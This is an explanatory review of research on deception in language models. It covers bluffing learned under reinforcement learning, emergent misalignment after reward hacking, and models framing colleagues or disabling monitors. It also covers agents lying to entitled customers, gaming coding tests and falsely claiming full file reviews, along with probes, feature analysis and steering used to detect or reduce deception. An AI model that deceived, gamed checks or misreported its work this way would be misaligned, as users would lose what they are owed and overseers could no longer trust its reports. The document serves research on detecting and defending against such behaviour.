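Whether training teaches a model to deceive in the first place depends on how well it rewards honesty. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies this with a model that must say whether a program is correct. If the model answers "buggy", it must supply an input that makes the program fail, which software can check. If it answers "correct", no test can confirm this, because the program might still fail on an input that wasn't tested.

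Suppose that a program has a fault that the tests miss. If the model calls it correct, it earns b points for certain. If it looks for the fault, it earns r points with probability p, which depends on its skill. The gain from bluffing is then

G = b − pr

One of the models, with 3 billion parameters, initially succeeded in 73.5% of its honest attempts (p = 0.735). If a bluff earns 1 point (b = 1), a successful honest attempt has to earn more than 1/0.735, or about 1.36 points, for honesty to score higher on average. At 1.2 points, honest attempts average 0.88, so training strengthens the bluff.

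But p can rise when training rewards only successful attempts, because the model gets better at finding faults. If p reaches 0.85, an attempt worth 1.2 points earns 1.02 on average, and honesty becomes the better strategy. Meanwhile, bluffs crowd out attempts, which leaves the model fewer chances to improve. Bottman and Oblomkov call this a race between the two effects.

The researchers could see honest attempts compete with bluffing in a logic task, where the model had to say whether a statement followed from given rules. When an honest attempt initially earned, on average, 95% as much reward as a bluff, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in four runs, then recovered to between 68% and 85%. At 80%, the model ended up bluffing almost always. The researchers also tried rewarding attempts at random, at the model's original success rate. This removed the reward for improving, and every run in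 which bluffing initially earned more ended in bluffing.

Setting the reward for an honest attempt at three times the reward for a bluff caused a different problem. Two models trained on programs began to call about half of the correct programs buggy.

Bottman and Oblomkov measured bluffing only on the tasks they trained, and their models were small. Their analysis still helps explain why hidden-role games differ from most work. An impostor can't win by admitting its role, so its p is zero and rewarding honest wins can't discourage bluffing. An agent at work can often finish the task honestly, and it has less reason to bluff as it becomes more skilled. It is more likely to learn to bluff when a task is too hard for it and nobody checks the result.

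*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) describes an extreme case of missing checks. Human raters often see only part of what an agent has done. Under these conditions, reinforcement learning for task success raised the deception rate to nearly 100% in role-playing, shopping and search tasks.

Competition for an audience can have a similar but much weaker effect. In *Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025), two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, wrote sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Twenty simulated people chose between two messages at a time, and the researchers trained the model on the one most of them preferred. The prompts told the models to remain truthful, but harmful behaviour increased in nine of ten comparisons. The largest increase was 189%, in Qwen's disinformation on social media.

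Many of the underlying rates are small. That 189% increase was from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%. Llama's disinformation on social media fell from 7.8% to 5.5%. In sales, one form of training increased Qwen's misrepresentation by 57%, from about 9 pitches in 1,024 to about 15. The same training raised Qwen's win rate in comparisons by less than 0.1 percentage points, so it's doubtful that the misrepresentations helped it sell. El and Zou tested the models on new products, candidates and news stories, but only in the tasks used for training, so their results show that competition can encourage deception within a task, not that the deception spreads to other tasks.

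### Training that spreads

Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it behave badly in unrelated situations, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers trained a model to write insecure code without telling the user it was insecure. The model then praised Nazis, gave dangerous medical advice and lied about facts.

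Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how training on incorrect answers affects honesty in *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on correct or incorrect answers to questions about medicine, mathematics and code. On one part of MASK, a benchmark that gives models a reason to lie, the honesty score was 55 after training on correct medical answers and 38 after training on incorrect ones. On another benchmark, which checks whether a model's final answer contradicts its own reasoning, the deception rate was 22% after training on correct medical answers and 34% after training on badly wrong ones.

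The results varied by subject. Training on badly insecure code left the deception rate at the original model's 27%, while subtly insecure code raised it to 32%. Training on incorrect mathematics even improved honesty on one part of MASK. But in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) trained models on as few as 36 items from personality questionnaires, and this changed their behaviour well beyond those items.

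In these experiments, the models learned from examples that researchers had chosen. A closer parallel to training on games is reward hacking, in which a model earns its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. For instance, a coding model might end a program before the tests run, so that no test can fail. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that models that learned to reward hack in its own training environments became more broadly misaligned. *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) describes these models as cooperating with malicious people and trying to undermine oversight.

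Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found a weaker effect in open models. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained four models on coding tasks that they could pass by cheating. The prompt described the cheats and told the models not to use them, but all four learned to cheat. The researchers then made each model a trading assistant whose programme would expand if one more human colleague broke the rules. The model could frame somebody by fabricating a violation, and one 32-billion-parameter model did so in 27% of runs. Most of the models behaved worse on this test, or on one about disabling a monitor, than models trained the same way without the chance to cheat. The largest, GPT-OSS-120B, hardly changed.

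A model that learns to cheat on coding tests and then frames a colleague is misbehaving in a situation very different from its training. Training a model to win at Werewolf could have a similar effect, since winning also involves deception. But Werewolf allows lying, whereas the models that cheated on coding tests had broken an instruction.

### Does permission stop the spread?

Anthropic's study suggests that this difference matters. When the researchers added a statement to the training prompt that reward hacking was acceptable, the model still learned to hack, but the behaviour no longer spread. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues tested this technique, called inoculation prompting, on models that learn from examples (*Inoculation Prompting*, 2025). When they changed the training prompts to ask for the unwanted behaviour, the models learned less of it in four settings.

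An experiment with insecure code suggests a likely reason. Researchers trained models on the same code as before, but with users asking for insecure examples for purposes such as teaching a class. These models didn't show broad misalignment on the standard tests. Writing insecure code that users didn't ask for is what we would expect of a malicious assistant, but a helpful assistant would be just as likely to write it on request, so training on the requested code is less likely to change the model's general character.

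Evidence is mixed on whether giving a model permission to cheat during reinforcement learning prevents it from misbehaving elsewhere. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B on coding problems with incorrect tests, so that a correct solution could fail. One of their prompts said that the only goal was to pass the tests and that reward hacking counted as aligned behaviour. Models trained with such permission were about as well-behaved as models that had never learned to cheat. Golechha and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with six versions of the prompt, ranging from a ban on cheating to a request for it, and found no clear benefit from permission. But they ran each version only once, and the spread of misbehaviour they were trying to prevent was inconsistent to begin with.

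If permission to deceive does limit how far deception spreads, training on Werewolf should spread it less than training on a task where deception breaks the rules. The model can lie because the werewolf role calls for it, without becoming a generally dishonest assistant. Wichers and colleagues also found that a prompt protects better during training if it strongly elicits the unwanted behaviour beforehand, as assigning the werewolf role does. Giving the model a deceptive role makes hidden-role games poor tests of its propensity to deceive, but may also make them safer for training.

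By this reasoning, games that let the model choose whether to deceive could be riskier. In Four Bridges, nobody tells the informed player to deceive, so training on the score would reward deception without giving the model a role that explains it. The results from He and colleagues are consistent with this account but don't test it, because all their games gave the same kind of permission. Researchers could test it by training two copies of a model on the same game, one with a prompt that allows lying and the other with a prompt that forbids it.

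*Evolving Deception* (2026) found that explicitly allowing deception in a bidding game made it more frequent, although the win rate of the strongest models without extended reasoning fell from 80% to 66%.

Teaching a model that a behaviour is acceptable in general may not give the same protection as saying so in a prompt. Jose and Stastny trained a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a useful way for developers to find flaws. The model then spoke favourably of hacking, even when challenged, but after it learned to hack, it became more misaligned than a model that had never seen the documents. Jose and Stastny argue that the documents failed to override an existing association between hacking and bad character. Lying to a customer would probably need such an override, but bluffing in Werewolf may not, because people already treat it as fair play.

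Permission to deceive during training can also hide bad behaviour instead of preventing it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, which is close to lying in a game that allows it. The training prompt told the model to answer trivia incorrectly and everything else truthfully and helpfully. They then asked it unrelated questions, such as how to make money quickly. When GPT-4.1 had learned from its own false answers, it gave no misaligned replies under a similar prompt or one with the opposite meaning. Under the exact training prompt, 11.6% of its replies were misaligned, even though the questions weren't trivia. When it had learned from another model's answers, the figure was 21.6%.

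In reinforcement learning, a model mostly learns from its own play, which may limit this problem. But the bad behaviour could still return when a prompt resembles the game, and a test that uses only ordinary questions would miss it. To detect it, researchers would need to include prompts with a secret, a goal and another party whose interests conflict with the model's. The AI-LieDar conversations have these features to some extent, and so does a prompt that asks an agent to negotiate a purchase for a client.

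## Do detectors and remedies tested in games work elsewhere?

A game could be useful even if a model's rate of deception in it is a poor guide to how often the model deceives in other settings. Researchers can easily produce many examples of deception in a game and use them to develop ways to detect or reduce it. But these methods may fail elsewhere if they respond to something that accompanies deception in the game, rather than to the deception itself.

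### How a probe works

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. Each layer of its network represents every token as a list of numbers called activations. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso looked for signs of deception in Phi-4, an open Microsoft model with 40 layers and 5,120 activations per token at each layer.

To train a probe, researchers collect examples that differ in honesty, such as answers from a model told to pretend it is honest and answers from the same model told to pretend it is dishonest. They run the model on each example and record the activations (a) at one layer. Then they choose a weight (w) for each number, and a constant b, so that the sum

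score = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₁₂₀a₅₁₂₀ + b

is high for the dishonest examples and low for the honest ones. The model itself doesn't change. Once the researchers have the weights, they can score text from any other setting.

AUROC is the chance that the probe gives a randomly chosen deceptive example a higher score than a randomly chosen honest one. If two deceptive examples score 0.9 and 0.6, and two honest ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the deceptive example scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A figure below 0.5 means the probe tends to rank honest examples as more deceptive.

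A probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when deception is rare. For example, a probe with an AUROC of 0.99 might catch 95% of deceptive messages while flagging 5% of honest ones. If one message in 100 is deceptive, 10,000 messages would produce 95 correct alarms and 495 false ones. The problem is smaller in Among Us, where two of the seven players are impostors.

### Did the probe detect deception or the impostor?

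One of the probes that Golechha and Garriga-Alonso tested was trained on short honest and dishonest statements unrelated to Among Us. In Among Us games, its AUROC was 0.94 for lying and 0.99 for deception, which they defined as any statement or action meant to mislead. GPT-4o-mini had labelled each step of the games for lying and deception.

The probes weren't simply detecting false statements, because they failed on TruthfulQA, a set of true and false answers to factual questions, when no prompt told the model to be dishonest. The researchers suggest that the model wasn't being deceptive in that test. When they gave it the start of a false answer about what happens if you cross your eyes for too long, it wrote that your eyes would get tired and sore, not that they would get stuck.

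But the probe may have detected the impostor role instead of deception. Each impostor's prompt states its role and lists both impostors, and crewmates almost never lie. GPT-4o-mini also had access to each player's role when it labelled the steps, which may have influenced the labels. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso call the deception label "very correlated" with the role and accept that their probes might work for uninteresting reasons. The probes also reacted to harmless uses of words such as "suspicion".

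A probe could match both published figures by detecting only whether a player is an impostor, not whether the player is deceiving anyone. Suppose a set of games contains 700 steps, 200 of them by impostors, and only impostors deceive, in 190 steps. A probe that flags every impostor step catches all 190 and wrongly flags 10 of the 510 honest steps. Counting ties as half, its AUROC for deception is 0.99. If impostors lie in only 132 steps, the same probe wrongly flags 68 of the 568 steps without a lie, and its AUROC for lying is 0.94. The real rates of deception and lying may be different.

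Researchers could tell these explanations apart by comparing impostors' deceptive statements with their honest ones, which holds the role fixed. A detector that only picks up on role would have an AUROC of about 0.5 on this comparison, while a deception detector would still do well. The labels should come from the game record, which shows whether an alibi is false, or from a judge that isn't shown the roles.

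Researchers could make the same comparison among innocent players in games that give them a reason to mislead. In Avalon, Merlin is on the good side but can lose the game for it if the other side recognises him. Because players on both sides may lie, *Looking Into The Past* (2026) tries to detect deception in individual Avalon messages rather than players' roles. In *WOLF* (2025), a study of Werewolf, speakers marked 69.4% of their own statements as deceptive, and villagers often admitted to hedging or leaving things out.

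### The same probe on other kinds of deception

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested a similar probe on ten sets of conversations with Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google. Golechha was also on this team. They trained the probe by telling the model to pretend to be an honest or a deceptive person. Its AUROC averaged 0.689, with a high of 0.984 on a task where the prompt explicitly told the model to lie and a low of 0.374 on MASK questions about well-known facts.

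The MASK result is relevant to the question about roles because, in that part of the benchmark, the honest and dishonest answers both come from prompts that pressure the model to lie, so a probe can't tell them apart by detecting the pressure. The test is close to comparing an impostor's honest and dishonest statements, and the probe did worse than guessing. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson, and an airline executive asked whether the company had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may treat honesty as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. The probe also flagged harmless fiction.

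This suggests why the two studies got different results. A probe trained on instructions to be deceptive should do best where the prompt gives the model a deceptive task, as the impostor's prompt does. But the studies used different models and training examples, so this doesn't prove that the Among Us probe was detecting roles.

The activations contained the information needed to detect deception. When Natarajan and colleagues trained and tested probes on the same kind of conversation, the AUROC was at least 0.993 for nine of the ten sets. However, the probes did not transfer well to other kinds of conversation. Across 2,000 probes, the wording of the honest and dishonest instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the choice of training facts explained 2.5%.

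Picking the best wording for each set of conversations raised the average AUROC to 0.797, but the researchers picked after seeing the results, which inflates the figure. In a fairer test on artificial conversations, they matched each probe in advance to one of 16 kinds of deception, such as bluffing or forgery. The matched probe beat the general one for 12 of the 16, so developers may need to know what kind of deception they are looking for. None of these tests involved agents that plan over many steps or use tools.

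### Features that stayed inactive during lies

Researchers have also looked for deception with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into thousands of "features". Another AI model labels each feature based on the text that activates it. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) tested such features in a game modelled on Secret Hitler, in which players secretly belong to the Liberals or the Fascists. The model starts in the sixth round as the Fascist leader, with an invented history of the earlier rounds, and the other players demand to know its side. A law in the game forbids lying, but nobody enforces it. All 38 models lied at least once, although some had only a few chances.

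In Gemma, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive during these lies. In Llama 3.3 70B, DeLeeuw and colleagues adjusted more than 100 features related to deception, but the model kept lying about its side. The adjustments could work for simpler topics, since turning down a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

These results seem to conflict with those from Among Us, where one feature in the same Llama model, labelled as promoting honesty, distinguished impostors from crewmates with an AUROC of 0.967. But Golechha and Garriga-Alonso chose features by how differently they responded to honest and dishonest prompts, while DeLeeuw and colleagues searched for features by label. The labels are another model's guesses, and one feature chosen for Among Us was labelled as relating to deception but had an AUROC of 0.182, meaning it was usually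 less active in impostors. A feature could also score well in Among Us by detecting the impostor's role, whereas DeLeeuw and colleagues looked for activity during particular lies.

In both studies, adjusting these features didn't make the models honest. In Among Us, small adjustments left impostors playing as usual, and large ones produced nonsense such as "HONESTY IS THE BEST POLY". A feature can help detect deception without contributing to it.

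DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success with unlabelled features in 149 prompts about insider trading. Their activations separated responses where the model made the trade from those where it refused. However, the features that differed most concerned topics like securities regulation and code for executing trades, so they may have distinguished trading from refusing without detecting deception.

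### Steering a model towards honesty

Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) had more success at changing behaviour in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They wrote 50 scenarios in which a model has made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the person affected asks about it. Each scenario has two prompts, which differ only in a final instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers used the model's activations under the two prompts to find a direction that separates honest from dishonest responses, much as they would to train a probe.

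They then used this direction to change the activations while the model was writing. If a token fell on the dishonest side of a threshold, they moved it to

target = honest average + α × honest standard deviation

where α sets the strength. Suppose that honest responses average 4 on this scale with a standard deviation of 0.5, and that the threshold is 0. With α at 2, the target is 5. A token at −3 moves to 5, while a token at 1 stays where it is.

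The direction came from self-reports, but it also worked in quite different settings. Steering with it raised Llama 3.3 70B's honesty score on MASK from 53.6% to 81.2%. In Among Us, steering only the impostors raised the crewmates' win rate from 49% to 95%. Herbster and colleagues also tested it on *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models trained to hide a particular behaviour. With this steering, an AI investigator discovered the behaviour in about 80 to 90% of cases. The rate was about 40% with the benchmark's own version of steering, which adds the same vector to every token.

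The Among Us figure is hard to interpret because crewmates also win when impostors play badly. This form of steering reduced Llama's general abilities, which may have made the impostors less effective as well as more honest. A gentler version, which moves tokens less when they are close to the threshold, preserved those abilities better and still raised the crewmates' win rate to 80%. Lost ability therefore probably doesn't explain the whole effect, but researchers would have to read the impostors' statements to know how much came from honesty.

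Other attempts have been less successful. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*, a digest on the forum LessWrong, describes a study in which honesty steering did worse than simple prompting and further training. Herbster and colleagues attribute their better results to their training examples and careful choice of layer.

### Two remedies in Four Bridges

Chang and colleagues (2026) developed a remedy called CATCH (Continuous Adversarial Training for Consistent Honesty). It trains a small set of added weights towards honest answers and away from dishonest ones, while disturbing the model's inputs to make honest answers harder to produce. According to Casey and colleagues, CATCH matched the steering method on MASK, Among Us and *AuditBench* and preserved more of the model's usefulness.

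Casey and colleagues then tested both remedies in their own game, in which one player knows which room is deadly. The open model Qwen3.6-27B played the informed role with three copies of Gemma 4 31B, in 49 runs for each condition:

| Condition | Deceptive runs | Somebody entered the deadly room | Informed player alone in a food room |
|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 86% | 92% | 80% |
| Steering, α = 0 | 67% | 80% | 76% |
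| Steering, α = 12 | 35% | 69% | 71% |
| Steering, α = 24 | 4% | 12% | 35% |
| Steering, α = 36 | 0% | 0% | 27% |
| CATCH | 6% | 22% | 37% |

The fall from 86% is far too large to be chance, but the difference between 0% and 6% is only three runs. The 4% at α = 24 also understates the model's deception, because in another 29% of runs it behaved both honestly and deceptively, often steering somebody towards the deadly room before disclosing the danger.

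Some honest warnings were more effective than others. Only 4% of listeners openly doubted the strongly steered model, which gave longer warnings, compared with 37% for the CATCH model, which usually wrote a single line. In one run, a player who had claimed the deadly room accused the CATCH model of trying to steal a food room and kept to the original plan.

Casey and colleagues limited the model's private notes to 300 characters, which may also have hidden some damage from steering. When they replayed recorded games without the limit, the notes became more repetitive as the steering got stronger. They also ran the model with its extended reasoning turned off, so the results may not apply to frontier agents that reason at length. *CAT-Qwen*, by kibiddd, describes a similar set of honesty-trained weights for the same model, also intended for use without extended reasoning.

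### Honesty or a push to disclose?

A single mechanism might underlie deception in all these settings, and both remedies might act on it. The best evidence for this is that steering worked against dishonesty with different causes, including instructions, the incentives of a game and earlier training. Herbster and colleagues tested a version of Llama that had become less honest after training on risky financial material. Steering it with the direction they had found in the original model raised its MASK score from 46.2% to 79.4%.

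But the remedies may instead have made the models more likely to disclose what they know. In the 50 training scenarios, the model knows it has made a mistake, and omitting it counts as dishonest. An impostor, a model with a hidden behaviour and the informed player in Four Bridges also have something to disclose, so models that had become more inclined to disclose information in general would seem more honest in all three cases. The LessWrong digest describes a similar effect, in which training on 770 examples of admitting factual errors led models to admit hidden objectives in unrelated tasks.

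MASK is the strongest evidence against this explanation, because it tests whether a model's statements contradict its beliefs. A model can't score well just by volunteering more information if that information is false.

The strength of steering needed in Four Bridges is some evidence against a fully shared mechanism. At α = 0, steering moves dishonest tokens to the average for honest self-reports, but the model still deceived in 67% of runs. To reduce deception to 4%, the researchers had to aim 24 standard deviations beyond that average. These standard deviations are for whole-response averages, and individual tokens vary more, but reducing deception in the game still seems to have required steering well outside the range of ordinary honest reports.

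A few private notes also suggest that disclosure is not always honest. In one strongly steered run, the model planned to announce the deadly room "to build trust" while taking a safe room for itself. In one of the CATCH model's few deceptive runs, it wrote that it was lying, then falsely warned the others that a safe room was dangerous. These are single examples, and the notes may not reflect what caused the behaviour.

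Both remedies used the same training data, so their similar results are weaker confirmation than they seem. Four Bridges also shares two researchers with the earlier work on the steering method and one with CATCH, so a replication by another team would be valuable.

Researchers could test whether the remedies make a player honest or only more forthcoming by applying them to a player in Four Bridges that doesn't know which room is deadly. An honest player would say that it doesn't know, but one pushed only to disclose might invent a warning. Researchers could also test an agent with a legitimate secret, such as the highest price its client will pay. An honest agent could keep the secret without lying, while one that only discloses more would give it away.

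## Do game results predict how agents behave at work?

A detector or remedy that works in a game may fail elsewhere, and a model's game score may predict its behaviour elsewhere just as poorly. A simple check is to test the same models in a game and on tasks that resemble work, then compare their rankings. Researchers have rarely done this deliberately, but several tests from 2026 share enough models for rough comparisons.

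### Honesty and winning as an impostor

Ahn and colleagues directly compared 12 models' scores on the public part of the MASK honesty benchmark with how often the same models won as impostors in the Minecraft version of Among Us. If honesty makes a model a worse deceiver, the more honest models should win less. The correlation was −0.16, which is in this direction but far too weak to distinguish from chance.

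Across all 1,152 games, ten more points of honesty multiplied the odds of winning (the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing) by an estimated 0.92, with a 95% interval from 0.80 to 1.06. A model that wins half its games would instead win about 48%, with an interval from 44% to 51%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the games provide only 12 different honesty scores. With so few models, even a fairly strong relationship could go undetected.

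Some models with similar honesty scores had very different win rates as impostors. Kimi-K2.5 scored 58 and won 67% of its impostor games, while Gemma 4 26B scored 55 and won 36.5%. Win rates fell slightly as honesty scores rose, mainly because of two Gemini models that scored about 48 and won often.

The relationship is probably weak, because a model's win rate depends on how well it lies as well as how willing it is to lie. Suppose that an impostor that never lies wins 20% of its games, and that lying at every meeting adds 40 percentage points for a skilled liar and 20 for a clumsy one. A skilled model that plays its assigned role fully but is honest everywhere else will win 60% of its games, while a clumsy model that lies everywhere will win 40%. The more honest model would fall behind only if its honesty also restrained it inside the game. If it lied at only a quarter of the meetings,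 for example, it might win 30%.

Wins in this game also depended more on killing than on lying, so the comparison is weak evidence of whether game results can predict honesty. Games in which the model chooses whether to deceive are a fairer test.

### A refund that the company owes

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes KnownLieBench, a simulation of customer service. The model works for a company in one of eight areas, including refunds, security deposits, health insurance and debt collection. It can read the company's policy and the customer's record, send messages, and close the case by choosing one of two outcomes. Another model plays the customer, who can also look up the policy.

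In 64 of the 112 cases, the policy entitles the customer to what they want. In the rest, refusing is correct. Before each conversation, the model answers a neutral question about what the policy gives this customer. The researchers score only the entitled cases in which it answers correctly, so ignorance of the policy can't explain a later denial.

Each model handles the cases under three sets of instructions. The control version tells it to follow the policy accurately. The incentive version adds a private note about the company's interests. In the refund cases, the note says that cash refunds count against the agent's record and tells the agent to avoid one "by any means available to you in the conversation". The note doesn't mention lying, but it puts strong pressure on the model to lie. The last version tells the model to deny the entitlement and gives examples of false excuses.

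For five of the 18 models, the table gives the share of scored cases in which the model made a false claim, averaged over customers with low, medium and high trust in the agent.

| Model | Control | Incentive | Told to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2% | 2% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1% | 13% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2% | 53% | 86% |

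Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro lied almost equally often when instructed to, but DeepSeek lied four times as often as Gemini when they had only an incentive. The two models would probably have looked alike in a hidden-role game.

GLM-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 also played Four Bridges, the game about a deadly room, where they were deceptive in 78% and 59% of runs. The apparent mismatch between these rates and the models' behaviour at work may come partly from different definitions of deception. Liu and colleagues count only false claims, and their judge, GPT-5.1, has to quote the agent's exact words. They instruct it not to count steering a customer towards another option, or leaving out the one they are entitled to, as a false claim. Casey and colleagues count both steering and omission as deception.

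In all their deceptive runs of Four Bridges, GLM-5.2 and Sonnet 5 either withheld the information or lured another player. If only false claims counted as deception, both models would score close to zero in the game too, apart from any lies in the few runs that mixed honesty with deception. The difference in definitions could therefore explain nearly the whole gap.

The settings also differ in what the listener knows, and this difference points to the same conclusion. A customer who asks for a refund already knows what to ask about, so the agent can't hide the entitlement just by saying nothing. In Four Bridges, GLM-5.2 almost stopped deceiving once the other players knew there was a secret to ask about. This is consistent with GLM-5.2 not volunteering inconvenient facts but not denying them when asked. The game may have predicted GLM-5.2's behaviour towards customers quite well when the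 other players were as well informed as the customers.

A case in which the customer doesn't know about an entitlement would be closer to the original game. KnownLieBench's main scores don't show how GLM-5.2 would treat such a customer, because they don't measure whether a model stays silent.

Liu and colleagues also found that a listener's trust affects how often lies succeed much more than it affects how often agents lie. A lie usually counted as a success if the customer missed it and didn't get what the company owed them. Among the 11 models that lied most, the rate of lying when they had an incentive to lie stayed near 38% whether the customer began with low or high trust, but the share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18% with low trust to 58% with high trust. This is another reason an impostor's win rate depends on its opponents.

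### When temptation changes the ranking

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model that is honest under ordinary conditions stays honest under temptation. Its 1,532 tasks cover 28 professional settings, such as clinical medicine and aviation safety. In some tasks, the model must report what its tools found, even though a tool may have failed. In others, it must write code that passes tests. The longest tasks are projects in which new facts arrive and the model must correct its earlier work.

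Every task has a neutral version and an induced version with the same facts, files and tools. The induced version adds one of four temptations:

- Pressure threatens a bad consequence, such as replacement after a missed deadline.
- An incentive offers a benefit, such as a better ranking.
- Opportunity weakens the checks, for instance by making the system trust whatever review status the agent reports.
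- Conflict adds a competing demand, such as preserving an earlier conclusion despite new evidence.

The researchers count as deception any false or misleading statement and any action that misrepresents the situation, so both gaming a test and lying about it can count. Each cell in the table gives the rate of deception in the neutral version, then in the induced version.

| Model | Reports on tools | Coding | Long projects |
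|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 19.1% → 78.4% | 7.2% → 43.5% | 50.5% → 98.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 23.8% → 80.6% | 4.3% → 21.9% | 21.7% → 99.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 4.5% → 45.5% | 11.1% → 27.3% | 5.5% → 84.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.2% → 36.8% | 1.6% → 31.7% | 1.5% → 47.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.1% → 66.6% | 13.2% → 28.0% | 54.7% → 97.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 11.1% → 36.2% | 22.2% → 68.1% | 53.1% → 78.6% |
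| Claude Opus 5 | 9.3% → 36.0% | 20.4% → 64.4% | 58.3% → 83.3% |
| Grok 4.5 | 6.0% → 54.8% | 4.9% → 40.1% | 3.1% → 99.6% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 4.9% → 27.1% | 2.2% → 10.7% | 33.1% → 94.0% |

Temptation raised every rate, but by very different amounts. On long projects, Grok 4.5 had the second-lowest rate in the neutral version and the highest in the induced version, while Claude Opus 5 went from the highest to the third-lowest.

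A rank correlation summarises such changes. It is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, −1 when they reverse it, and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. Calculated from the table, the rank correlation between the neutral and induced versions is 0.63 for coding, 0.48 for reports on tools and −0.10 for long projects. For long projects, then, results from the neutral version are almost no use for predicting which models will give in to temptation in the induced version.

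Dishonesty in one kind of work doesn't reliably predict dishonesty in another either. Among the induced versions, reports on tools and long projects correlate at 0.67, but coding correlates at −0.13 with the reports and −0.30 with the long projects. These figures are rough because they come from nine models, but they make it unreasonable to expect a single game score to predict dishonesty at work in general.

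Four of these models also played Four Bridges, but the game would have been a poor guide to choosing one for honest reporting. GPT-5.6 Terra was by far the most honest of the four in the game, deceiving in 6% of runs. Under temptation, it was the most deceptive of them in reports on tools and, by a small margin, in long projects. In coding it was the least deceptive.

The induced versions have some of the same problems as games. A manager who tells the agent to preserve a conclusion comes close to ordering a false report, so part of the increase in deception may be obedience. Models may also become suspicious. The researchers gave Claude Opus 5 tasks with one temptation, then added three others in turn. Its rate of deception fell from 58.7% with one temptation to 19.3% with all four, while its rate of outright refusal rose from 24.2% to 57.0%. Results from a scenario that makes deception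 look very tempting can therefore understate how often a model would deceive when faced with a subtle temptation in ordinary work.

In reports on tools, incentives produced the most deception in eight of the nine models, while pressure produced the least in seven. This slightly supports using games to predict behavior at work, because most games also give the player an incentive, in the form of points. But the models in these tasks also had a professional duty to report accurately, which Werewolf players don't have.

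### Claiming to have read the files

Every test so far has given the model a reason to deceive. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested agents without such a reason in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked agents to review a set of files and report the scope of their review. The tasks included a security audit of a billing service and a check of mathematical proofs. The files fitted within each model's memory, and nobody hid or broke anything to make the work impossible.

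The researchers then compared each report with the record of what the agent had opened. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as "touched" if the agent saw a single line that appeared in no other file. Even so, the 12 models missed at least one file in 68% of 1,140 runs. In about half of these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything. In another 27%, it didn't mention that it hadn't. Smyth and colleagues call both kinds of report misleading.

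Seven of the models also played Four Bridges. The last three columns below cover only incomplete reviews.

| Model | Deceptive in Four Bridges | Misleading reports | Left out the gap | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 100% | 75.5% | 1.9% | 73.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% | 59.0% | 0% | 59.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 100% | 75.6% | 65.9% | 9.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 94.9% | 37.3% | 57.6% |
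| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59% | 82.7% | 18.7% | 64.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49% | 96.2% | 39.7% | 56.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6% | 90.2% | 56.1% | 34.1% |

Models that deceived more in the game were generally better at admitting gaps in their work. The rank correlation between deception in the game and misleading reports is −0.78. Terra misled its user in nine out of ten incomplete reviews.

These results do not establish that models that deceive in the game are honest at work. If only explicit claims of a full review count as misleading, the correlation changes to 0.30, so its sign depends on how researchers treat omissions. The three OpenAI models also have the three highest rates of misleading reports. Each developer's models ran in that developer's own coding software, which may have affected how they wrote their reports. With so few developers, it is hard to separate any effect of the software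 from a relationship between behavior in the game and behavior at work.

Grok 4.6 does seem to withhold information in both the game and the work task, while rarely making false claims in either. It withheld information in 69% of its Four Bridges runs and didn't mention the gap in 66% of its incomplete reviews. Terra was not consistent in this way. It openly named the deadly room in most of its runs but often didn't mention the files it had skipped.

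A likely reason for the mismatch is that a model has more to keep track of when it reviews many files than when it plays Four Bridges. In Four Bridges, the model learns one simple fact from a message and decides what to do with it. After reviewing many files, it may write that it checked everything because reports usually end that way, without consulting its record of what it read. Smyth and colleagues test only whether the record contradicts the report, not whether the model intended to deceive, so some of the false reports may be carelessness. KnownLieBench removes much of this uncertainty by first checking that the model knows what the customer is entitled to, and Claude Sonnet 5 hardly ever lied there.

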